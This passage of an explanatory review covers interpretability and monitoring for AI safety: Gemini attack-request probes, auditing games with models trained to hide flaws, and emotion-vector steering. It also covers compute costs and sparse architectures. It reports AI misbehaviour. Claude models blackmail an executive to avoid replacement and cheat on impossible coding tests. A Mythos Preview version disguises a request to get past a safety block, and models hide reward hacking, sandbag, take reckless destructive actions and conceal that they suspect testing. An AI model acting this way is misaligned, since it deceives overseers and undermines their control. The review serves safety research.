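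Probes add little to the cost of running a service because they use activations the language model already computes. Having a second language model of similar size read every conversation could double that cost. But a probe can become unreliable if developers train the model against it, because the model may learn to avoid triggering the probe instead of dropping the behaviour it detects.

### Google's probes for Gemini

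*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has used the paper's findings in the public version of Gemini. Detecting these requests is difficult because they look a lot like legitimate security work. For example, someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 is probably a student or a security engineer.

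The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input. It made the longest test prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attack requests as stories. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read each prompt and judged whether it was an attack.

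| Detector | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
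| Probe also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The plain linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, although a similar probe had ranked harmful prompts to Gemma 2 almost perfectly in DeepMind's earlier comparison with dictionaries. A good result on one kind of input therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The probe missed the attacks because it averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each token of an attack request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. If the request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

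Using the highest score instead of the average fixes this but can cause false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 100 tokens will almost never cause a false alarm, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens will do so about 59% of the time. The probe in the second row of the table raised false alarms on 82% of ordinary long prompts.

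As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it is no longer linear. It then averages the scores within every window of ten tokens, using weights, and takes the highest average. One odd token can't easily raise the average of a whole window, but a short request can still stand out in a long prompt. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to test about 2,500 probe designs. The two designs kept for comparison also relied on the highest scores.

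Training on long prompts worked too, but cost 22 times as much. The activations from a full set of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of Google's chips, so engineers have to move them in and out during training. The selected probe was nearly as accurate without this expense.

The selected probe still missed many disguised attacks, including 42% of those rewritten as stories and 26% of those that developed over several turns of a conversation. Flash missed 21% and 14%, respectively. These attacks didn't exploit any knowledge of the detector, and the researchers don't expect their methods to do much against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

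### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that is almost always right can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, that a probe catches 99% of harmful conversations, and that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, the probe will probably catch the harmful one. It will also flag

$$0.001\times 99{,}999\approx 100$$

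harmless ones. There are therefore about 100 false alarms for each true one, and any given alarm has slightly less than a 1% chance of being right. Catching 100% of harmful conversations instead of 99% would make almost no difference to this ratio. To reach one false alarm per true one, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

At the same rate of harm, the error rates of Gemini's selected probe on short prompts would produce about 770 false alarms for every true one. The real figure could be quite different, because nobody has published how common attacks are and the test used only coding prompts, which resemble hacking more than most conversations do. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the threshold. This helps explain how a probe that misses so many disguised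 attacks could still score well on their overall measure.

One remedy is to check the probe's uncertain cases with a more expensive detector. In the team's version, the probe clears prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, while Flash classifies the rest. Using Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either detector alone, and one setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide enough that the exact ranking could change, but the saving is far too large to be due to chance.

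In the invented example, a second check that dismissed 99 of every 100 false alarms would bring the ratio down to one to one. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. The harm from false alarms also depends on what each one triggers. A hundred do little harm if each only triggers another automatic check, but they would be unacceptable if each closed somebody's account.

The Gemini study covers users' requests, not what the model does in response. Experts can recognise and label a request for an attack, but labelling a model's private intention to deceive is much harder.

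### Auditing games

In an auditing game, teams search a model for a planted flaw, as in the exercise Amodei described. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known example in March 2025. They trained a model to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the scores' designers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

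This was good evidence that people can find a concealed flaw without being told what it is, but four teams studying the same model are too few to estimate well how often they will. If each team had only a 40% chance of success, three or more would still succeed about 18% of the time. A later game involved sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify which ones were sandbagging.

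Auditing games with human players are also hard to repeat, since nobody can play again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it many more models to investigate. These 56 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, are all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Between them they have 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, flattering the user, or writing code that passes tests by copying in the expected answers.

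The team planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. It then trained all of them not to confess. Some received a weaker version of this training, which showed them replies with the confession removed, and others received a stronger version, which also penalised confessions directly.

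In each investigation, the auditor could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and summaries of an automatic behavioural test | 30.9% |
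| Chat and many forced openings to the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and many messages written by the model as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools all test the model's behaviour. Each uses a helper model to write a varied set of prompts, runs them all and gives the auditor the results. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because it often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have asked the model to continue plain text, it never did.

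Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by about 3.5 points on models with the stronger training. The most useful tools were activation oracles and a steering vector made from replies that began with a confession. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little overall.

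Tools that read a model's internals clearly helped in some cases, though the averages don't show it. One model was sceptical of regulation whenever users asked about a specific AI law. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two behavioural tools, so even in this case access to the model's internals wasn't necessary.

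### Evidence that the auditor didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence and still not help the auditor. On the model that copied expected answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The auditor saw these but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, and a better one might have made the connection, so the benchmark may underestimate what internal tools can contribute.

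Some tools made the audits worse. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those. In a real audit, such a confession could persuade people that a safe model is dangerous. The benchmark's scores barely reflect this problem, because an auditor that makes nine false accusations and one correct guess gets full marks. The auditor also knows from its instructions that there is a planted behaviour to find, which nobody auditing a new commercial model can know.

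Results with newer tools are mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, reports that tools such as activation oracles have not given auditing agents clear gains. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with a natural language autoencoder than without one. Agents with the autoencoder could succeed even without access to the model's training data. These findings may be compatible, because the two tools are trained in different ways and a result on one misaligned model doesn't establish an advantage across 56 models.

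### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

The way researchers plant a flaw can determine which tool works best at finding it. Asking a model to continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on the AuditBench models that had learned their flaws from documents, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw can easily write another. A flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training would probably leave no such documents to reproduce. On the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool did better than chat by more than about two percentage points.

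Internal tools can have an unfair advantage too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* showed that a narrowly trained model's activations can reveal its training topic even on unrelated text, and other researchers have since confirmed this on some models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with models trained to keep a secret word. Some of them developed activations so biased towards the secret that internal methods looked unrealistically good.

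In the main experiments, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped an auditor guess the secret in most settings. But when the auditor asked for the secret directly, forcing the model to start its reply with chosen words worked very well, and internal methods did worse. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the secret may not be in the activations. Internal tools work best on prompts that make the model use the hidden information, and an auditor who doesn't know what is hidden may struggle to write such prompts.

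Training can also damage a model organism in ways that affect the test. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined small models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and afterwards they often couldn't explain a decision when asked. Comparing methods on these models would underrate the simple method of asking a model why it did something. When the team retrained the models more gently, the logit lens tended to reveal more of the rule in those whose general ability recovered most.

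The team then planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, one each for gender, age and race. The racial bias led the model to choose lower doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent investigated 163 versions of the model, with or without tools that work on the model's internals. The J-lens, a sparse autoencoder and steering towards honesty all helped the agent on models with the racial bias. Steering lowered its score by 0.21 on a five-point scale on models with the age bias. Without such tools, the best predictor of the agent's success was how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

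More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. The J-lens showed more of the racial bias in versions that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in versions that had kept more of their ability to chat. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Still, they make it risky to rank tools using one set of planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage on planted flaws carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

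### Comparing neurons before and after training

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what changed. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which is possible because neurons, unlike dictionary features, keep their identity when training changes the weights. They applied the method to models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The method helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, in some cases from the weights alone. Shone and Dunlap also found that retraining tends to reuse functions that neurons already had.

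Neurons can also work as detectors without any training. A researcher or a Claude agent picks neurons whose descriptions and J-lens readouts match the kind of text to be detected. Trained classifiers usually do better, so this method is most useful when there are no labelled examples, such as when an auditor has just thought of a new problem and wants to check a large set of transcripts for it.

"Unlearning" is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget facts about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A developer who tested such a model's behaviour would see it answer badly and might conclude that it is safe to release. But if the facts are still in the weights, someone may be able to recover them. This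 result supports internal checks more strongly than most auditing games do, because unlearning changes the behaviour that people would normally test.

### Desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Internal methods can also help explain why a model misbehaves in some runs and not in others. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions. They started with 171 words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. For an emotion $e$, the vector was roughly

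$$v_e=\bar{x}_e-\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}_e$ is the average activation over the stories about $e$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all the emotions. The researchers then removed the main patterns of activity found in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion.

The emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

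To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team returned to the simulated office in which the model can blackmail an executive to save itself. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one treated the scenario as a possible test so often that it never attempted blackmail. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs of one scenario. They then added or subtracted an emotion vector scaled to 5% of the typical length of the residual stream.

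| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

They found a similar pattern on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It could cheat by noticing that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced and using a formula that works only for such lists. Across all seven tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

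Such large effects from small changes are good evidence that the directions influence the model's choices. But negative emotions didn't always lead to worse behaviour. Steering towards "sad" reduced blackmail, as did steering towards "happy". Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. The blackmail rate also fell with strong steering towards "angry", but this wasn't an improvement, because the model often told the whole company about the executive's affair and could then no longer use the secret as a threat.

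The "desperate" vector would also make a poor alarm by itself, because it can respond to someone else's desperation. It was very active while the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text and don't keep a lasting record of any one character's state. They also stress that the results don't show that the model feels anything.

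### The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model when the card appeared in April, describes one of the most extensive uses of interpretability methods before a release. Staff combined dictionary features, activation verbalizers and steering with ordinary behavioural tests.

They used internal evidence partly to judge the behavioural tests. According to *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the card, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural audits. Good behaviour in those transcripts is weaker evidence of how the model acts when it thinks the stakes are real. The 29% is rough because internal tools can miss suspicion, as the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 did. The model also occasionally reasoned about how a grader would score its work without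 mentioning this in its written reasoning.

In very rare cases, some early versions of the model broke rules and tried to hide it. In an episode quoted in a forum post titled *claude mythos preview system card*, a safety system stopped the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising the request, which a further check stopped. During this and similar episodes, features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic concluded that these versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where the written reasoning left this unclear.

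The evidence counts against the most innocent explanation, that the model misunderstood the rules. But it is less decisive than the word "aware" implies, because a feature labelled "concealment" might respond to any text about getting around a restriction, regardless of what the model intends.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same online summary, reports that steering the model towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, steering towards calm had reduced both blackmail and cheating.

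The two results come from different models and situations, so they needn't conflict. In the blackmail scenario, the danger was that the model would do something drastic under pressure, which calm might well prevent. When a model is about to delete something it shouldn't, the danger is that it will act without thinking, and a little anxiety may help. Sonnet 4.5's response to steering away from "nervous" fits this explanation. A developer who made a model calmer to prevent blackmail might make it more careless with other people's files.

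Anthropic also monitored the model's internals during training. *Section 4b* of the summary describes an automatic system that identified dictionary features for reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and regularly sampled training transcripts. Finding a problem during training is more useful than finding it in a finished model, because developers can still change the training. But serious misbehaviour is rare, which causes the same difficulty as with probes. If a feature for deception is also active when the model reads a detective story, people will have to sort through many harmless transcripts.

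### What newer models' reports contain

Anthropic reported similar findings in its later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and internal analysis indicated that it was aware of transgressing as it did so. It also often suspected that it was being tested or reasoned about how it would be graded, and did not always say so. Anthropic judged its overall behaviour slightly worse than Mythos Preview's but better than other developers' models.

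This kind of evidence can change how a developer fixes a problem. Clearer instructions might stop a model from deleting files if it doesn't represent this as forbidden. They are less likely to help if the model does represent it as forbidden and deletes the files anyway, and the developer then needs to find out why the user's goal outweighed the rule. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used verbalizers to diagnose problems in this way and checked the results with other methods.

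Probes are the simplest internal measurement, and they still have the most direct effect on decisions. In a system like Gemini's, a probe's score can trigger a safeguard within a single conversation without anyone having to interpret it. The OpenAI finding on GPT-6 Astra that Lindsey cites is about how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning, and it doesn't involve reading activations. Anthropic's investigations of real incidents do use internal methods, but their task is easier than an audit's because they start from one known action instead of an unknown flaw.

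## Computing, storage and labour for the largest models

Linear probes need few resources at any model size. Training a dictionary or describing every neuron takes far more data and work, and some of these requirements grow faster than the size of the model.

### Storing activations

The recordings of the residual stream that researchers use to train dictionaries can be enormous. The size of a recording in bytes is

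$$\text{tokens}\times\text{layers}\times\text{width}\times\text{bytes per number}.$$

Kimi K3 has 93 layers and a width of 7,168. Storing one activation vector per layer at two bytes per number takes $93\times 7{,}168\times 2\approx 1.33$ million bytes per token. Four prompts that each fill K3's million-token context would produce 5.3 terabytes, nearly as much as the model's weights at the same precision. A training set of 3 billion tokens would produce 4,000 terabytes.

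Recording a single layer cuts this to 43 terabytes, but the dictionary then covers only that layer. Researchers can also train the dictionary as the activations arrive and discard them afterwards. But they then have to run the model again for every new dictionary, so a team that plans to train hundreds has good reason to store the activations.

Finding rarer concepts takes more text as well as a larger dictionary. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear about three times in 3 billion, probably too few for training to pick it out. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, reaching concepts ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many features. It also takes ten times as much text, and because the encoder computes every feature for every token, computation rises about a hundredfold. Researchers can save effort by choosing text rich in a concept, but only if they already know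 which concept they want.

### Gemma Scope 2

The clearest example of the resources required is Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries that Google released in December 2025 for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. The five models have about 44 billion weights in total, so the dictionaries have more than twenty times as many parameters as the models.

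Most of these tools cover one layer at a time. There are sparse autoencoders at three places in every layer and a transcoder for every MLP layer, in several sizes and with several levels of sparsity. Cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, exist only for the two smallest models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, explain that their size grows with the square of the number of layers, because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. With $L$ layers, $F$ features per layer and width $d$, the output vectors contain

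$$F\,d\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

numbers. For K3, 100,000 features per layer would require 3.1 trillion numbers, more than K3 has weights. Output vectors for a separate transcoder at each layer would require only 67 billion.

The team skipped multiplications for inactive features, which reduced the computing so that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. This didn't shrink the dictionary, which the team had to split across many chips. The team also built each multi-layer dictionary from finished single-layer ones, leaving out features that nearly duplicated one already chosen from an earlier layer. For the three larger models, it settled for dictionaries that cover just four layers.

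Tracing a circuit through the whole of Gemma 3 27B with this release therefore requires single-layer transcoders. McDougall and colleagues generally found, as Anthropic had, that these produce larger graphs. If Lange's argument about skipped steps is right, the larger graphs may also be more faithful.

### Models with a trillion weights

Gemma 3 27B has about a hundredth as many weights as K3. The company Goodfire has trained dictionaries on open models much larger than Gemma, starting with two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes these as the first public dictionaries for any model of that size. Goodfire later trained one on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight predecessor of K3.

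For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire recorded one layer over 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed recording took about 33 terabytes. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives 100 tokens per second as an example of a naive speed, and at that speed the job would have taken almost a year. The team instead modified SGLang, a program companies use to serve models to customers, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines can finish the job in six hours.

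Serving software is fast partly because it batches tokens from unrelated documents, cuts long documents into chunks and divides the model's weights among several GPUs. A researcher who simply saved the activations would get fragments with no record of which text they came from. Goodfire's version labels each activation vector with its document and position. It first copies the vectors to a spare area of GPU memory, and a separate process then moves them to disk while the model keeps running. The team also saved time by recording activations only while the model processed existing text, which it can do many tokens at a time, and not while it generated new text one token at a time.

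Goodfire used the dictionary to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it. This is good evidence that dictionaries are practical on a trillion-weight model. The dictionary may still be incomplete, since it covers only one layer and earlier dictionaries missed many concepts even in smaller models.

*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a similar program, now available free to anyone, that can read and change activations at 34 kinds of location in a model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes more than 40 times as many tokens per second as the standard research library. Lin's team compared its output with that of other programs on more than 50 models and found that some of the other programs were giving wrong results. Such bugs are a serious risk for interpretability because researchers can't easily tell from an activation's numbers that it came from the wrong layer.

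Fitting a Jacobian lens needs little storage but a lot of computing per token. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, fitted one to K3 using only 14 short passages. Each passage required 7,168 backward calculations through the network, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and the whole job used about 592 GPU-hours. Goodfire's recording of 3 billion tokens used about 480 GPU-hours, though on a smaller model and possibly on different GPUs. At the same rate per passage, the 1,000 prompts that Anthropic used for its own lens would take about 42,000 GPU-hours on K3. Reading a vector with a fitted lens takes little computing.

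In one of Fireworks AI's tests, K3 copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on either a sum or citrus fruit. The visible text was the same both times, but arithmetic words appeared in the readout at nine of ten positions when K3 concentrated on the sum, and citrus words at eight of ten when it concentrated on the fruit. Neither set of words appeared in the other condition. Fireworks AI also drew up 20 lists of relevant words for ten prompts and found at least one word from every list near the top of K3's readouts. That result means little, because the company had used those readouts to choose the lists. The same lists provided a fairer test on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, where 19 of the 20 produced a match. This test was still easy to pass, since one word at any sampled layer and position was enough. The company didn't intervene on the activations, so the study doesn't show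 that K3 uses these concepts in its reasoning.

Cammarata extends the claim about readable neurons to K3, but the detailed measurements Goodfire has published since then come from a model with 35 billion weights, about one eightieth as many as K3.

### A smaller share but a larger number

inneratom-ai repeated a sparsity test that Tigges and colleagues had run on one model, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. To estimate how much of a network someone would have to read to account for its predictions, the study measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

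In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
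| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

People who think networks are already clean can cite the falling share, since a larger model can do without a larger share of its neurons on any given token, as one would expect if neurons were becoming more specialised. A full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would still have twenty times as many parts, and sceptics can cite that increase. The two findings are compatible, and neither shows whether a person could understand the neurons that remain. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

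The increase may be partly due to how the test works. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them less absolute error. Factors other than size also matter, since the 2-billion-weight Granite model needed more neurons than the 7-billion-weight OLMo.

The count is also a poor measure of the effort needed to answer a narrow question, because it includes whatever the model needs to predict ordinary text, such as grammar, topic and spelling. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found for choosing between "is" and "are" had only about 200 neurons.

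Needed neurons are harder to count in mixture-of-experts models. K3 runs only about 1.8% of its experts on each token, so including the idle experts in the count would make it look extremely sparse even if every neuron in the chosen experts were essential. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same rule for which neurons to count. In the Granite family, the larger of two mixture-of-experts models also needed more neurons per token, mostly because it has more layers.

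K3's router sends an average expert one token in 56, so collecting a given number of examples for each of that expert's neurons takes 56 times as much text as in a dense model. An explanation of an answer must also cover the router, because a neuron can contribute only if the router selects its expert. In two other models, inneratom-ai found that the router's sorting of tokens can make neurons look more specialised than they are.

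### Agents as researchers

Gemma 3 27B has about 1.33 million neurons. One person spending ten minutes on each would need about 110 working years to describe them all, so language models write most descriptions of neurons and features. A single attribution graph also takes a trained person an hour or two.

The older method relies only on texts that activate a neuron, whereas agents like those of Tigges and colleagues also run experiments. For example, an agent studying the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" might see a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and guess that the neuron detects computer security. It could then write several sentences about firewalls, run them through the model, find the neuron inactive and try another explanation.

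*NeuronScope* (2026) divides the work of describing neurons among several agents with different roles. They propose explanations, separate the different patterns a neuron responds to, and revise the descriptions using the neuron's recorded activations. The paper criticises earlier methods for giving one description to neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which makes the description vague, and for never checking a first attempt against the data.

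Prices for the older method give a lower bound on the cost of describing a whole model. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (0.09 cents per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.57 cents per feature), compared with about $200,000 for previous methods. A gated neuron needs two descriptions, one for each sign of its activation, so Gemma 3 27B needs about 2.7 million descriptions.

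Nobody has published comparable figures for K3, but its size allows a rough estimate. If each neuron has three vectors as wide as the residual stream, K3's 2.8 trillion weights have room for at most about 130 million neurons, or 260 million descriptions. The last column below assumes that an agent spends one dollar on experiments for each description, an arbitrary amount chosen only to show how quickly the total grows.

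| Model | Descriptions | Llama 3.1 price | Claude 3.5 Sonnet price | Agent at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.7 million | $2,300 | $15,000 | $2.7 million |
| Kimi K3 | up to 260 million | $220,000 | $1.5 million | $260 million |

The estimates use old prices and leave out the cost of running the model to collect examples. Still, a university group could afford simple descriptions for Gemma 3 27B, and a large company could afford them for K3. Agents that run experiments would cost so much on K3 that researchers would probably use them only on neurons that already interested them.

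### Catching the agents' mistakes

Agents can write plausible descriptions that are wrong. The usual safeguard is a detection test like the one Tigges and colleagues used, and McDougall and colleagues apply one to dictionary features. The test is scored against recorded activations, so a description can't pass just because the judge finds it convincing. Simulation tests can also catch errors in the strength and timing of activations.

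These tests are much better at checking when a neuron is active than what it does. A description can identify the right passages and still omit the neuron's effect on the model, as the automated description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron did. Finding such an omission requires reading the neuron's output vector or switching the neuron off.

People can also check a random sample by hand, though this is a poor way to detect rare mistakes. If they examine 300 descriptions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Across the neurons of Gemma 3 27B, an error rate just under 1% would still leave about 27,000 wrong descriptions. An auditor looking for a hidden flaw could not tell whether the relevant neuron's description was among them.

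### Unwritten reasoning and closed models

Developers will need more of this work if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other oversight methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason silently closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that continues, models with better pretraining will tend to write down less of their reasoning.

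Studying a model's residual stream takes more storage and labour than reading its written reasoning. A 500-token page of reasoning is a few kilobytes of text that another language model can read in seconds. K3's residual stream for the same page takes up about 670 megabytes, and someone still has to work out what the numbers mean.

Most outsiders can do this only for open models. Neuronpedia offers more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data, and a search over 50 million features and other vectors. All the models it lists have public weights. Even when weights are public, outsiders may not have the hardware to run the model. At two bytes per weight, K3 would fill about seventy GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Fireworks AI ran it on eight newer GPUs, presumably by storing the weights less precisely, but even that is more than many university groups have.

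For closed models, the developers decide what others can check. testingthewaters regrets that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's results on neurons apply to private architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. The same problem affects published audits. For example, outsiders can't run the "concealment" features in Claude Mythos Preview on other transcripts to check what they respond to.

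## Networks trained to have sparse or named parts

The methods described so far look for structure in a network after it has been trained. Developers can instead make a network easier to read through training, by limiting its connections, tying parts of it to named concepts, or teaching it to predict its own internal states. With limited connections, a circuit can consist of the model's own weights, which avoids the errors that a dictionary or transcoder would introduce. However, this approach requires training a new model, and the findings may not apply to the models in use.

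A readable design could replace the standard one in frontier models only if it were as capable as an ordinary network at about the same cost. Its readable part would also have to cover the computation that matters. Named parts that explain a model's grammar don't help an auditor find a decision to deceive that happens elsewhere in the model.

### SoLU and the features it may have hidden

Anthropic tried a readable design in 2022 with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). It makes the neurons in a layer compete:

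$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i=z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four inputs are 1, each output is only 0.25. A large input to one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a pattern spread over many neurons shrinks. This pushes training toward giving each feature its own neuron.

Three of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from. They quickly found a plausible meaning for 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. But models with SoLU performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after SoLU, but this step may have undone some of the gain in interpretability. Normalisation scales up a layer's output when it is small, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can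 regain its strength. The researchers suspected that SoLU had made some features clearer and others harder to find. Someone who looked only at the clear neurons could wrongly conclude that they understood the whole layer.

### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They usually tightened this limit over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

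Each neuron has so few connections that it can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates. Sparsity also gives individual coordinates a significance they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a program. To find the circuit for a task, they attached an on/off switch to every node, which could be a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. Switched-off nodes stayed at their average value over the training data. An optimiser then searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The sparse models' circuits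 were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

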